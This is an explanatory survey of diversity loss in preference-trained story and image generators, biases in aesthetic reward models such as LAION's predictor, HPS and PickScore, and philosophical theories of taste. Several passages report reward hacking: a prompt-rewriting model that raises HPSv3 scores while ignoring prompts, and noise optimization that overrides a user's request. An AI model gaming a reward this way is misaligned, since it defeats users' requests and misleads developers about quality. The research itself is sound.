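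The paper's main result, a 74.6% increase in "story diversity" over DPO with 6.4% lower quality, comes from a task in which the model listed five keywords for a story title. The gain was much smaller when an ordinary Llama model turned the keywords into paragraph-long stories. At the same threshold, sets of 16 stories contained 15% more distinct words than with DPO, and their reward model score was 2% lower. At the loosest threshold, they contained 30% more distinct words and scored 7% lower.

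Chung and colleagues tested both methods on their own data. Their method produced more variety, while the one from Lanchantin and colleagues tended to score slightly higher on quality. A developer can mistake a change in length for a change in variety, so *Diverse, not Short* selects pairs of similar length. With only 3,000 pairs, it increased variety on four creative tasks, with small gains or losses in quality.

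Newer methods score a group of outputs together. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measures variety with a determinant, a number calculated from the similarities between all the responses. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0.75 when s is 0.5 and 0 when the texts are identical, even if both are good.

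*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) describes a method that rewards variety in genre, style, tone and names. If eight stories share a prompt, a name that appears in only one of them scores 1, a name in five scores 0.43 and a name in all eight scores 0, before an adjustment for how strict the developer wants to be. Because a model could otherwise earn points for varied nonsense, a story receives this reward only if it meets a minimum standard for fitting the prompt, being complete and containing no commentary about itself.

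Their method raised measures of variety by more than 9% on average over the alternatives while preserving overall quality. But it labels each story's tone as humorous, somber or neutral, and the reward is full only if the three are about equally common, even if the prompt is about a child's funeral.

Two other recent methods aim to let users control variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) ties different kinds of answer to explicit tokens, and *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to vary its answers on demand. Such control would suit fiction, since a writer may want 20 different premises but a consistent voice once the story is under way.

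### Changing the texts a model learns from

Base models are more varied than assistants, so another approach is to make more use of them. Li and colleagues, in their study of OLMo's training stages, cite research by West and Potts in which base models beat their trained versions at tasks that call for unpredictability, including creative writing. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos began by training a base model on 18 million tokens of fiction and other creative writing. They then restored its ability to follow instructions by adding back part of the difference between the ordinary assistant's weights and the original base model's:

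new weights = fiction-trained base + s · (assistant − original base)

When s is 1, the model regains all of the assistant's training, including whatever made its writing uniform. Lowering s keeps more variety but makes the model worse at following requests.

Variety alone doesn't make stories better. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examined a model that went straight from base training to reinforcement learning that didn't reward creative writing. The model kept almost all of the base model's variety on story prompts but won only about half of its quality comparisons.

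A writer could instead draft with a base model and have an assistant polish the result, but polishing could remove the variety, as it did when assistants revised students' essays. Having the assistant choose among several drafts without rewriting any would avoid this, although a judge biased toward predictable text would still tend to choose the safest draft.

Chakrabarty and colleagues have studied edits by professional writers as a way to repair AI prose. These edits offer a more precise signal than choices between separate stories. The original and edited versions share a plot, characters and a similar length, so the differences show which phrases an expert objected to. But an editor who sees only one story about a lighthouse has no reason to change the setting, so edits are better suited to removing clichés than to varying plots. A reward model trained on edits may also learn only to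 detect human writing, as it may with pairs of human and machine stories.

How a developer trains on rewritten text also matters. Boggia tried to stop a model overusing "not X but Y" in Italian speeches, essays and promotional texts. DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain answers raised the rate from 60 to 69 uses per 10,000 words, while supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain answers cut it from 75 to 2. Both experiments were small and they used different data, so they don't settle which method is better.

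Two uses of the construction per 10,000 words is well below the human rate of about 12 to 14 in Italian essays and speeches. Boggia had trained a small set of extra weights whose strength can be reduced, and at three-quarters strength the rate in essays reached 12.3. In speeches the rate was already zero at half strength, so they needed a lower setting. Writers sometimes need this construction, so the human rate for the genre is a better target than zero.

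### Plots, wording and what readers prefer

Most of these methods target word choice or the overall difference in meaning between outputs, and neither shows whether the plots differ. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, models lose variety in meaning more than in wording, so blocking phrases leaves most of the problem unsolved. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories' emotional arcs and types of opening still became more uniform under training methods designed to preserve variety. Rewarding varied genres doesn't ensure different plots either, because a model could tell the same story as a western and as a romance. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos do not include point of view among the features they reward.

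It is also unclear whether readers prefer the results. Zhang and colleagues' raters judged only variety. Paech and colleagues used models to score quality, as did Lanchantin and colleagues, while Chung and colleagues themselves judged the stories. Some of the tests also used older models. Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on systems from 2025 or earlier, and Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, writing in October 2026, trained Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, both from 2024. Larger models gained more from verbalized sampling, which is a reason to expect it to work on current models but doesn't show that it does.

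How much quality is worth giving up for variety depends on how people use the model. If the quality of stories follows a bell curve, the best of five independent stories is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical one, while the best of five near-copies is no better than the others. Someone who reads five drafts and keeps the best would gain from a varied model even if its average story were one standard deviation worse. Someone who reads only the first draft would get a worse story on average. Chung and colleagues asked which set contained the best story, which favors variety in the same way, so their result applies to people who choose among several drafts and may not hold for people who read only one.

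## Aesthetic scores as rewards for image generators

Image generators lose variety in much the same way as language models, because developers train both to produce whatever scores well. For images, the scores come from two kinds of model. An aesthetic predictor scores how attractive an image is without using the prompt. A preference model scores an image for a particular prompt, much as a reward model scores a story, so it can in principle give a high score to a grim, badly lit snapshot if someone asked for one.

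### The ratings behind the LAION predictor

The best-known aesthetic predictor comes from LAION, a nonprofit that releases open datasets. LAION's founder, the German high school teacher Christoph Schuhmann, built it alone. The predictor is a small neural network that uses CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as lists of numbers. It takes CLIP's numbers for an image and predicts how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?"

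Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced its origins through code, a blog post and an unlisted video. The predictor learned from three collections:

- 255,530 photographs from an English-language contest site, with about 210 votes each. Members scored each photograph against a theme, such as skyscapes.
- 146,372 AI-generated images, most of them with a single rating. The raters were 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active supplied 87% of the ratings.
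- 26,730 images from the web, which 18 LAION volunteers rated, again mostly once each.

The contest voters compared photographs within a theme, so they were not answering Schuhmann's question. The researchers who first collected the votes found that themes such as fear drew lower scores. A predictor trained on the raw averages may therefore give frightening pictures lower scores, however well they suit their theme. The researchers also found that voters disagreed most about unconventional photographs, but averaging the votes discards that disagreement.

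Schuhmann included each collection once, a choice he attributed to his "subjective taste". One enthusiast's rating of an AI image therefore counted about as much as the average of 210 contest votes.

### Models that score an image for a prompt

The main preference models are ImageReward, PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) series. Their raters received different instructions, and *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* compares them (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026). The label counts below come from *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), except the HPSv3 count, which comes from *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (Lim and Gandelsman, 2026). *Follow-Your-Preference++* gives 1.5 million for HPSv3. The accuracies are averages over four sets of human choices, as reported in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu,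 Yang and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Human labels | What raters were told | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 137,000 comparisons | Rank four images by match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness | 65% |
| PickScore | Choices covering more than 500,000 images | "Click the image you personally prefer" | 69% |
| HPSv2 | 798,000 choices on 433,000 pairs | Rank four images by personal aesthetic appeal, match to the prompt and image quality | 70% |
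| HPSv3 | 1.17 million comparisons | As for HPSv2 | 75% |

HPSv3's lead comes partly from being tested on its own dataset. It beats ImageReward by 76% to 59% on test pairs from that dataset, but only by 67% to 65% on pairs from ImageReward's.

*HPSv3++* (June 2026) is the newest model in the series. Earlier models learned mostly from images made by generators that are now outdated, so its developers used a stronger one, Qwen-Image, to make six images for each of 185,000 prompts. Annotators compared pairs of these images on how well they followed the prompt and, separately, on how good they looked, which included believable anatomy and a lack of obvious AI artifacts as well as color and composition. HPSv3++ correctly predicted 88% of the choices about following the prompt and 79% of the aesthetic ones, a gap one would expect if people agree less about beauty.

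Both figures are probably too high, because the developers filtered the labels, including those on the test pairs. They dropped any label that both HPSv3 and a general-purpose vision-language model disagreed with, which removed about 31% of the labels. Some of these were mistakes, but others may have been real preferences that existing models fail to predict.

### From filtering data to rewarding each denoising step

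Developers use these scores in three ways, and the simplest is to filter training data. LAION applied its predictor to the English-captioned part of a collection of 5.86 billion images. About 1.2 billion scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the first versions of its Stable Diffusion generator on images filtered this way.

Developers can also use a score to choose among finished images. The generator makes several images for a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Yuan and colleagues also selected samples by score to build preference pairs for inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. They generated 16 versions of each picture and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the preferred and rejected examples for DPO.

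The third use is reinforcement learning. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of perhaps 50 steps. The probability of producing a particular finished image is very hard to calculate, because many different paths lead to it. The probability of a single step is easy, because the model draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a bell curve that it has just computed. Researchers therefore treat each step as an action, in a procedure that Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, set out as follows:

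1. The state is the current noisy image x_t, the prompt c and the step number t.
2. The action is the next image, x_(t−1), which the model draws with probability π(x_(t−1) | x_t, c).
3. The reward is zero until the last step, when a reward model scores the finished image x_0.
4. As in GRPO for text, each image's advantage is its score minus the average for a group made from the same prompt, here divided by the group's standard deviation.
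5. Training raises or lowers the probability of every step that led to the image, according to its advantage.

Because the reward model scores only the finished image, a high score reinforces all 50 steps that led to it, including any that made it worse.

Many newer generators follow a fixed path from the starting noise to the image, which leaves no random choices to reinforce. A method called Flow-GRPO adds randomness to their steps to create such choices. Other methods calculate how a small change in the image would change its score, which is possible because the reward model is itself a neural network. They then adjust the generator to raise the score, without trial and error.

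### Images that score well and ignore the prompt

A preference model should lower the score of an attractive image that doesn't match the prompt, but it may not lower it enough. In an example from Lim and Gandelsman, the prompt was for a vintage black-and-white view of a White House hallway, but HPSv3 gave a color image 10.95 and a black-and-white one 9.28. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that gap would mean that 84% of people preferred the color image.

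They also showed that a model can exploit this flaw without any change to the image generator. They trained a language model to rewrite users' prompts for the generator FLUX.1, with HPSv3 as the reward. HPSv3 scored the new images above those from the original prompts 67.5% of the time. But Gemini, which compared the images on both looks and match to the prompt, picked the new ones only 12.5% of the time. In another test, with Stable Diffusion 3.5 as the generator, the language model could only list things to avoid in the image. The new images then won more than half the time by both measures. The damage from a flawed reward therefore depends partly on what the trained model can change.

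Liu, Yang and colleagues found that long training against their own reward model could also add unrequested objects or shift the style of the images.

### Loss of variety

The optimal policy has the same form for images as for stories, so as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the single highest-scoring image. The KL penalty slows this down, but *Beyond the Dirac Delta* points out that training estimates the penalty from images the model currently makes. Once the model stops making some kind of image, no samples of that kind remain through which the penalty could restore it.

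The paper measured this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with PickScore as the reward. In the table, DreamSim measures how different the images look from one another, and the Vendi score estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains.

| Training | DreamSim | Vendi score | Reward (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 79 | 0.27 |
| GRPO | 0.38 | 37 | 0.59 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.42 | 44 | 0.55 |
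| DRIFT | 0.57 | 45 | 0.92 |

DRIFT, the paper's own method, makes three changes to GRPO. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a cluster of similar ones, which leaves out extreme scores. It adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt during training. It also gives each image a capped bonus for differing from the rest of its group.

Because DRIFT uses DreamSim to calculate that bonus, the first column overstates its success. By the Vendi score, DRIFT recovers only 8 of the 42 points that ordinary GRPO lost, about one more than the KL penalty does. Its clearer advantage is a far higher reward at this level of variety. But that reward comes from PickScore, so it doesn't show that people would like the images more.

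The paper also offers a proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. But in the paper's own calculation, the total bonus for a path is a multiple of how much the finished image differs from the others. An unusual image can therefore beat one with a slightly higher score. This changes the best policy, as a diversity bonus must be able to do to be of much use.

As the images in a group become more alike, their scores bunch together. In one training run, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within a group fell from 1.07 to 0.82, while that of *HPSv3++* rose from 1.23 to 2.67. Its developers present this as a sign that the new model still detects differences in quality. But they had trained it to spread its scores out, and step 4 of the procedure divides by the standard deviation, so a wider spread has no effect by itself. The scores need to put the images in the right order.

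### Two rewards with opposite effects

The choice of reward can determine what the images look like. Yuan and colleagues trained one copy of BrushNet, an inpainting model, with HPSv2 as the reward and another with PickScore. The HPSv2 copy produced bright, detailed pictures with vivid colors, and the PickScore copy dimmer, simpler and more muted ones. GPT-4 rated the HPSv2 copy's pictures 81 for color and 79 for brightness, and the PickScore copy's 71 and 74. When they trained FLUX.1 Fill instead, the differences were in the same direction but were about one point or less.

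The researchers looked for the cause in 1,000 preference pairs from each model's training data. In HPSv2's data, the winning images scored 4.1 points higher than the losing ones for color and 1.4 points higher for brightness. In PickScore's data, the differences were −0.2 for color and zero for brightness. This explains why HPSv2 rewards vivid color, but it suggests that PickScore's raters were neutral rather than fond of muted images. The color and brightness ratings also leave out the untrained BrushNet, so they don't show how much training on each reward changed the color and brightness of its images.

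Yuan and colleagues responded by combining the rewards. Each reward model ranked the 16 candidates, and the images with the best and worst average ranks formed the preference pair. On one benchmark, GPT-4 gave BrushNet an overall score of 82.7 after training with PickScore, 79.9 with HPSv2 and 82.2 with the ensemble. For FLUX.1 Fill, HPSv2 was better than PickScore, and the ensemble again came close to the better one. An ensemble is therefore useful when a developer doesn't know which reward suits a generator.

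Averaging the reward models' scores cancels biases that point in opposite directions but preserves those the models share. The team later found that its ensemble still allowed some reward hacking, and developed a version that calibrates the models against one another.

### Subjects and styles that the LAION predictor favors

In their January 2026 audit, Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of images scoring above and below 6.5 in LAION's filtered dataset. They then ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art.

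On WikiArt, cityscapes, landscapes and portraits made up 39% of the images but 73% of those that scored at least 6.5. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a painter of French city scenes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached even 6.

Only 177 of the museum's images scored at least 6.5. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, and two printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, accounted for 55 of the 177. No work from the departments for Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the art of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas scored that high. Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze", in which art is judged by white, Western tastes.

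The museum's figures are weaker evidence of cultural bias than they appear. Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western tradition, also had no image above 6.5 and had the lowest median score of any department. European sculpture and decorative arts had only one image above 6.5 out of 37,709. The predictor seems to give photographs of objects low scores regardless of origin, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that its tendency to score flat, figurative art higher may explain part of the pattern. Comparing only paintings from different cultures would be a better test.

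Captions that mentioned women were more common among images scoring above 6.5 than chance would predict, while those that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. Taylor and colleagues connect this to the male gaze in Western art. The caption counts can't show whether the predictor responds to the women themselves or to the kinds of picture they appear in, such as posed portraits, but a generator trained on the filtered images learns from the same skewed selection either way.

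### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues studied preference models in October 2026, starting with the people who supply the labels. They asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces by either image quality or aesthetic preference. Participants believed that AI had made all the faces, but two in each set were real photographs. Participants then rated each face's attractiveness.

The researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set, so that AI artifacts could not affect the result. Participants tended to rank the photograph with the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked about quality (p = 0.0018). The effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference (p = 0.028 for the difference). But one photograph may have had better light or focus, which could have raised both its rank and how attractive the face looked.

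The team then simulated a leaderboard from these rankings, with real photographs competing against AI images. When the AI faces were much more attractive, they led by 124 Elo points, or about a 67% win rate. When the real faces were slightly more attractive, they led by only 12 points. A developer could therefore climb such a leaderboard by making faces prettier without making the images better.

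To test the preference models, the researchers edited 40 features of 100 celebrity photographs, one at a time and to varying degrees. Attractiveness was the feature that correlated most strongly with scores from PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and MPS, at 0.49 to 0.68. It ranked fourth for ImageReward, at 0.30. This may be because the instructions given to ImageReward's raters put the least emphasis on personal taste.

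Attractiveness was not among the top five features for the LAION predictor. That predictor was trained on people's ratings of how much they liked images, although Mannering and colleagues treat it as a control that did not learn from human preferences. Such ratings therefore don't always produce this bias. The kind of image people rate may also matter.

Optimizing for these scores can override what a user asks for. The researchers gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", then adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. A classifier's estimate of the faces' attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPSv2.1 score, which is supposed to reflect how well an image matches its prompt, went up as the images stopped matching it. In separate experiments, fine-tuning generators on preference scores also made the faces they produced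 younger and more often female.

### Fidelity or demographics

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, August 2026) offers a different explanation for some apparent biases. Xu took 210 photographs of real people and made their skin lighter or darker in small steps, leaving everything else unchanged. The LAION predictor and PickScore gave their highest scores at or near the original skin tone and lower scores for changes in either direction. If the models favored lighter skin, their scores should have risen as the skin became lighter. Changing the lightness of the background by the same amount lowered the scores about as much. Xu concludes that these models penalize departures from the original image, whatever the skin tone.

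Xu's results suggest that audits using AI-generated faces can be misleading. On such faces, the LAION predictor appeared to strongly favor darker skin. Choosing the highest-scoring of four versions shifted the skin tone by 26 degrees on a standard scale, about one step on the six-level Fitzpatrick scale. On real photographs, the shift was 0.2 degrees and not statistically significant.

The paper's title claims more than its results support. The penalty for changes in skin tone was clear for only two of the four models. On real faces, choosing the best of four by HPSv2 score still moved skin tone 4 degrees lighter, and choosing by PickScore moved it 3 degrees darker. PickScore also gave higher scores to strongly blurred faces, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for fidelity.

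The design also can't detect a bias between groups of people. If a model took one point off every photograph of people from a particular group, each person's original photograph would still score higher than its edited versions by the same amount, because both would lose the point. Xu therefore says that the results neither confirm nor refute an audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026), who compared matched sets of images showing people of different races and genders. By Xu's account, they found that ImageReward and HPS gave the highest scores to White subjects.

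A preference for fidelity doesn't explain the results for attractive faces either. Mannering and colleagues changed each feature in both directions, so if the models had only penalized editing, scores would have fallen in both cases and the correlation with attractiveness would have been close to zero. HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in two sets of unedited photographs.

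The audits complement each other. Taylor and colleagues show which existing images pass a filter, but not which feature makes them pass. Xu isolates one feature within a photograph but can't compare people. Mannering and colleagues also isolate features, but their edits of attractiveness may change other aspects of a face, such as its apparent age.

### A default taste and the right to override it

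A 2025 position paper by Guo, Qian and colleagues argues that aligning all image generators with one idea of beauty narrows artistic expression. According to Mannering and colleagues' summary of the paper, reward models give lower scores to abstract art and to faces with negative expressions, which limits what users can make. Xu reports that the paper found such penalties even when users explicitly asked for images that were not conventionally beautiful.

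The argument for a default taste is that most prompts leave the style open, so a generator needs some default. Without preference training it would still not be neutral, because its training images come largely from online shops, stock-photo sites and web hosts. Maerten and colleagues' experiment with personalized pictures also showed that people share some of their taste in images. Someone who needs a quick illustration of a dog is probably well served by a style that most people like.

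Both arguments can be right, because a default only has to apply when the user has not asked for something else. Developers can test this by requesting images unlike the default, such as black-and-white film, an abstract composition or a plain face, and checking whether preference training has made the generator worse at producing them. PixArt-α fails this test when its starting noise is adjusted to suit HPSv2.1.

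Mannering and colleagues apply the same principle to the scores themselves, which they think should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt mentions it. For other prompts, they replace the score S with

Ŝ = S + β₀ · A + β₁

where A is a classifier's estimate of the face's attractiveness. They choose β₀ and β₁ to make Ŝ reveal as little as possible about A while staying close to S. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The method can correct only for a bias that someone has already found and can measure. Lim and Gandelsman suggest a more general safeguard, in which a vision-language model first checks that an image matches the prompt and HPSv3 then scores only its looks.

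These corrections can't undo the effects of filtering the training data. A developer can rescore finished images at any time, but a generator that saw almost no abstract paintings in training may be unable to make a good one.

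## Whether creative quality has a correct answer

When researchers call a reward model biased toward attractive faces, they assume that a prettier face doesn't make a better picture. Someone who prefers such pictures could answer that the model has learned their taste correctly. Settling this requires knowing whether a judgment of quality can be mistaken, which philosophers have argued about since the eighteenth century.

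### Hume's true judges

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), described two common beliefs that seem to conflict. One is that feelings can't be wrong. If a thousand people hold different opinions about a matter of fact, only one can be true, but if a poem gives them a thousand different feelings, "all sentiment is right", because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. The other belief is that some works are plainly better than others. To Hume, ranking the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton was like saying a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

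Hume's solution is that feelings about art depend on noticing what is in the work, and some people notice more. He borrows a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. Both say it is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. People laugh at them both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

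A true judge, according to Hume, has five marks:

- Delicacy, which is the ability to notice small qualities, as the kinsmen did.
- Practice in the art, which includes going back to the same work. A first reading is hurried, and some florid writing pleases at first but soon palls.
- Comparison with many other works. Even a crude ballad has some merit, and a listener who knows nothing better will overrate it.
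- Freedom from prejudice. The judge sets aside friendship or enmity with the author and takes the point of view of the intended audience.
- Good sense, which the judge needs to see how the parts fit together and whether the work achieves its purpose.

Few people have all five, and the standard of taste is the joint verdict of those who do. By this measure, most preference data is poor evidence, because readers usually see two short texts and read each one only once. One MFA-trained reader in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study similarly worried about having picked the smoother excerpt over the more unusual one. Hiding the author's name removes one source of prejudice, but a judge still needs to know whether a story was meant for children or for readers of literary magazines.

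Hume also appeals to what philosophers now call the test of time. Fashion or authority can make a bad poet popular for a while, but Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and still pleased them in eighteenth-century London. One of Hume's own examples has since failed this test, which shows that a confident critic can be wrong even about a case that seems obvious. He thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison as to rank Ogilby with Milton, but Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* is now far better known than anything by Addison.

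Hume still considers some disagreements blameless, because people differ in temperament and live in different times and places. A reader may like Ovid best at 20, Horace at 40 and Tacitus at 50, and no standard can rank these preferences. If ten true judges compare two stories and split nine to one, the dissenter has probably missed something. But there may be no mistake if they split evenly between a comic story and a reflective one.

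Philosophers dispute whether Hume's standard of taste makes verdicts true or only better and worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* favors the second reading, on which it makes no sense to infer that a work is beautiful before anyone has felt its beauty. Others, including Jerrold Levinson, think that beauty for Hume is a disposition, like buoyancy. Cork is buoyant even if nobody puts it in water, and a poem could be beautiful before anyone reads it. When a reward model scores a story that nobody has read, the score can be right or wrong about the story itself on the dispositional reading, but on the other reading it only predicts how readers will feel.

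### How to find the judges

Hume's critics have long accused him of arguing in a circle. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) quotes the philosopher Peter Kivy's version of the charge, in which good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five marks, and people with the five marks are those who approve good works. If this is right, nobody could pick the judges without already knowing which works are good.

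Most of the marks avoid the circularity because researchers can check whether someone has read widely, reasons well and has no stake in the result without knowing which stories are best. Delicacy is harder to check because it means noticing the qualities that make a work good or bad. The key proved that the kinsmen had tasted something real, but not that a taste of leather makes wine worse.

Windsor replies that the test of time, meaning long and widespread admiration, identifies some good works without relying on the true judges. Critics can draw general rules from those works and use them to test how delicate people's taste is. Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery in London discussing Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. One points out that a disciple's receding hand is too large. The other accepts that figures in this kind of painting should be in proportion and so has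 to admit to missing a flaw. Repeated cases like this are evidence that the first visitor has the more delicate taste.

A developer could test readers in a similar way by planting a flaw in a good story, such as a character who mentions a letter before it arrives, and seeing who notices. The developer could then identify careful readers without first deciding which stories are best. But the test wouldn't show how much the flaw matters, and two careful readers could still disagree about that.

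The reply also depends on lasting admiration being independent of critics. Caravaggio fell out of favor in the mid-seventeenth century and came back into favor in the early twentieth, partly thanks to one art critic, Roberto Longhi. Windsor answers that it doesn't matter what starts the admiration as long as it becomes general and durable. That avoids the logical circle, but it weakens the evidence. If critics decide which paintings museums hang and books reproduce, and people come to like what they often see, general admiration may partly reflect the critics' choices.

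### Why anyone else should care

Even if researchers could identify the ideal critics, they would still have to explain why other people should care what those critics enjoy. In a 2002 paper, Levinson called this the real problem with Hume's standard of taste. A reader who loves simple rhymes, for example, already gets pleasure from them and may get none from T. S. Eliot.

Levinson's answer begins with masterpieces, works that have passed the test of time. Their lasting appeal suggests that they can give unusually rewarding experiences. Ideal critics are the people who can fully appreciate these works, so their enjoyment of another work is a sign that it can give such experiences too. Anyone who wants more rewarding experiences therefore has a reason to follow the critics' recommendations and develop similar tastes.

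Riggle (2013) explains in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* that Levinson takes a work's value to be its capacity to reward ideal critics, and their responses to be a way of tracking that capacity. On this view, quality is defined by how people respond under good conditions, but a single reader's preference is only evidence of quality and may be wrong. A developer who accepts this can say that stories are good because of what they do for readers and still say that a hurried label is mistaken.

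Levinson's answer works less well for readers who will never acquire the critics' training. Someone who reads a few poems a year may not get the reward that critics get from a difficult poem. In Kaufman and Baer's study, the ratings of college students and poets barely correlated, so the poets' verdicts were a poor guide to the students' taste. *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal* (Kieran, 2008) raises a problem even for readers who want to improve. Because character and life history affect how we appreciate art, we are unlikely to know how an ideal version of ourselves would respond to a given work.

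Levinson himself also worried that people who perfected their taste would all end up with the same preferences and lose what makes each person's taste distinctive. He replied that ideal critics would still have different histories, could choose differently among works of equal value, and would experience the same works in different ways. Riggle finds all three replies inadequate. For example, Levinson defines an aesthetic personality as a set of preferences, so two people with identical preferences have the same aesthetic personality even if their histories differ. Riggle also doubts that the worry threatens the ideal, because the reasons for wanting to be distinctive may not be aesthetic.

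Levinson's second reply is still useful for training. If critics rate a comedy and a tragedy equally highly, a reward based on their ratings favors neither. The optimal policy would write the two in the same ratio as the reference model, so perfect agreement about quality need not make stories more alike. In practice, small errors in the scores would favor one over the other, and a low β would magnify their effect.

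### Judgments that nobody can prove

In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant separated liking something from calling it beautiful. Someone who enjoys Canary wine should say only that it is pleasant to them. But someone who calls a thing beautiful "demands the same delight from others" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*). This means that others ought to agree, even if they don't.

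Nobody can prove that others should agree with a judgment of beauty. Kant describes a listener who dislikes a poem and won't be argued out of it by famous critics or their rules. Other people's praise can make the listener reconsider, but it can't replace the pleasure that a judgment of beauty rests on. Kant still thought it reasonable to demand agreement, because this pleasure comes from imagination and understanding working together freely, and everyone has those abilities. The pleasure must also not depend on personal interests, such as owning the work.

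If Kant is right, "Which story did you enjoy more?" and "Which story is better?" are different questions, and a majority vote can't prove the answer to the second. The Dutch survey of novels suggests that readers treat such questions differently.

*Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), by the British philosopher Frank Sibley, explains in more detail why such proofs fail. Sibley distinguished features that anyone with normal sight and intelligence can identify, such as a poem's meter, from aesthetic qualities that take taste to perceive, such as delicacy or power. The aesthetic qualities depend on the other features, but no list of those features guarantees them. Regular meter and rhyme can make one poem powerful and another monotonous. Sibley allowed that features can rule a quality out. For example, a painting entirely in pale colors can't be garish.

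Sibley's argument counts against any rubric that consists only of features a program could count, such as sentence length or the number of similes. Most rubrics for fiction instead use terms such as "vivid" or "character depth". The argument doesn't apply to these, but only because the grader needs taste to score each item, so the rubric just splits one judgment of taste into several. Adding up the scores creates a further problem because good qualities can interfere with one another, as when a joke that is funny on its own spoils a tragic scene.

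A reward model might work even if Sibley's argument is right. He denied that people can state sufficient conditions for an aesthetic quality, but he didn't deny that such qualities have a consistent connection with the words on the page. A model trained on thousands of choices could learn to predict which regular poems readers find monotonous, even if nobody could write down the rule. Without a rule to test the model against, developers would have to check it against people's judgments.

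### Disagreement without a mistake

Relativists about taste think that whether a work is good depends on a person's or group's standards. Their view is meant to explain the situation that the philosopher Max Kölbel defines in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), in which one person believes a claim, another believes its opposite, and neither has made a mistake. For example, one reader might believe that the shampoo story is better than the asylum story and another that it isn't.

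Kölbel argues that two readers can disagree about a matter of taste without either being mistaken. A simple proof seems to rule this out: if a claim is true, the reader who denies it is mistaken, and if it is false, the reader who makes it is. Kölbel replies that the proof assumes a claim is true or false for everyone. If truth in matters of taste depends on a perspective, each reader is mistaken only if they believe something untrue from their own perspective. The two still disagree, because neither could accept the other's claim without giving up their own.

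A personalized reward model has the same structure, since it scores a story separately for each reader. Under relativism, readers can still be mistaken about their own preferences. Someone who skips a page or misreads the ending can choose the story they would like less if they read both properly. A developer could therefore correct for careless reading, but would have no reason to treat a minority's firm preferences as noise.

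Relativism has more trouble with Ogilby and Milton. If someone firmly preferred a page of random words to any story, a relativist would have to call that judgment right from the person's perspective. Many people would sooner conclude that the person had misunderstood what a story is. Hume's mixed position accounts for both kinds of case because it allows faultless disagreement when works are close in quality or suit different temperaments, but not when one is far better.

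### Taste and social position

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that good taste reflects social position. His book *Distinction* (1979) draws on a survey of 1,217 people in France in the 1960s, whose preferences followed their education and class. For example, Bach's *The Well-Tempered Clavier* appealed mostly to highly educated people, while *The Blue Danube* appealed more to people with less education. Bourdieu concluded that people learn their tastes at home and at school, and that those with prestigious tastes use them to set themselves apart.

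In *Contingencies of Value* (1988), the literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith raised a similar suspicion about Hume's argument. Hume explains disagreement with the true judges as a defect in the people who disagree, so he never questions the judges' own tastes. Smith also thought that the test of time partly sustains itself, because once a work becomes a classic, schools teach it and writers imitate it, which shapes the taste of its later judges. *Does "Great" Art Exist?* (Zahrádka, 2014) likewise criticizes the idea that a canon's survival shows that its works have objective value.

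A taste can have social causes and still be sound. Most people need schooling to read Chaucer in Middle English, as they do to follow a proof, and that schooling helps them notice what is in the text. But schooling can also teach people to admire whatever their teachers admire. The MFA-trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment agreed with one another far more than general readers did, perhaps because they noticed more or because they had attended similar programs. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having experts from different literary traditions judge unfamiliar work.

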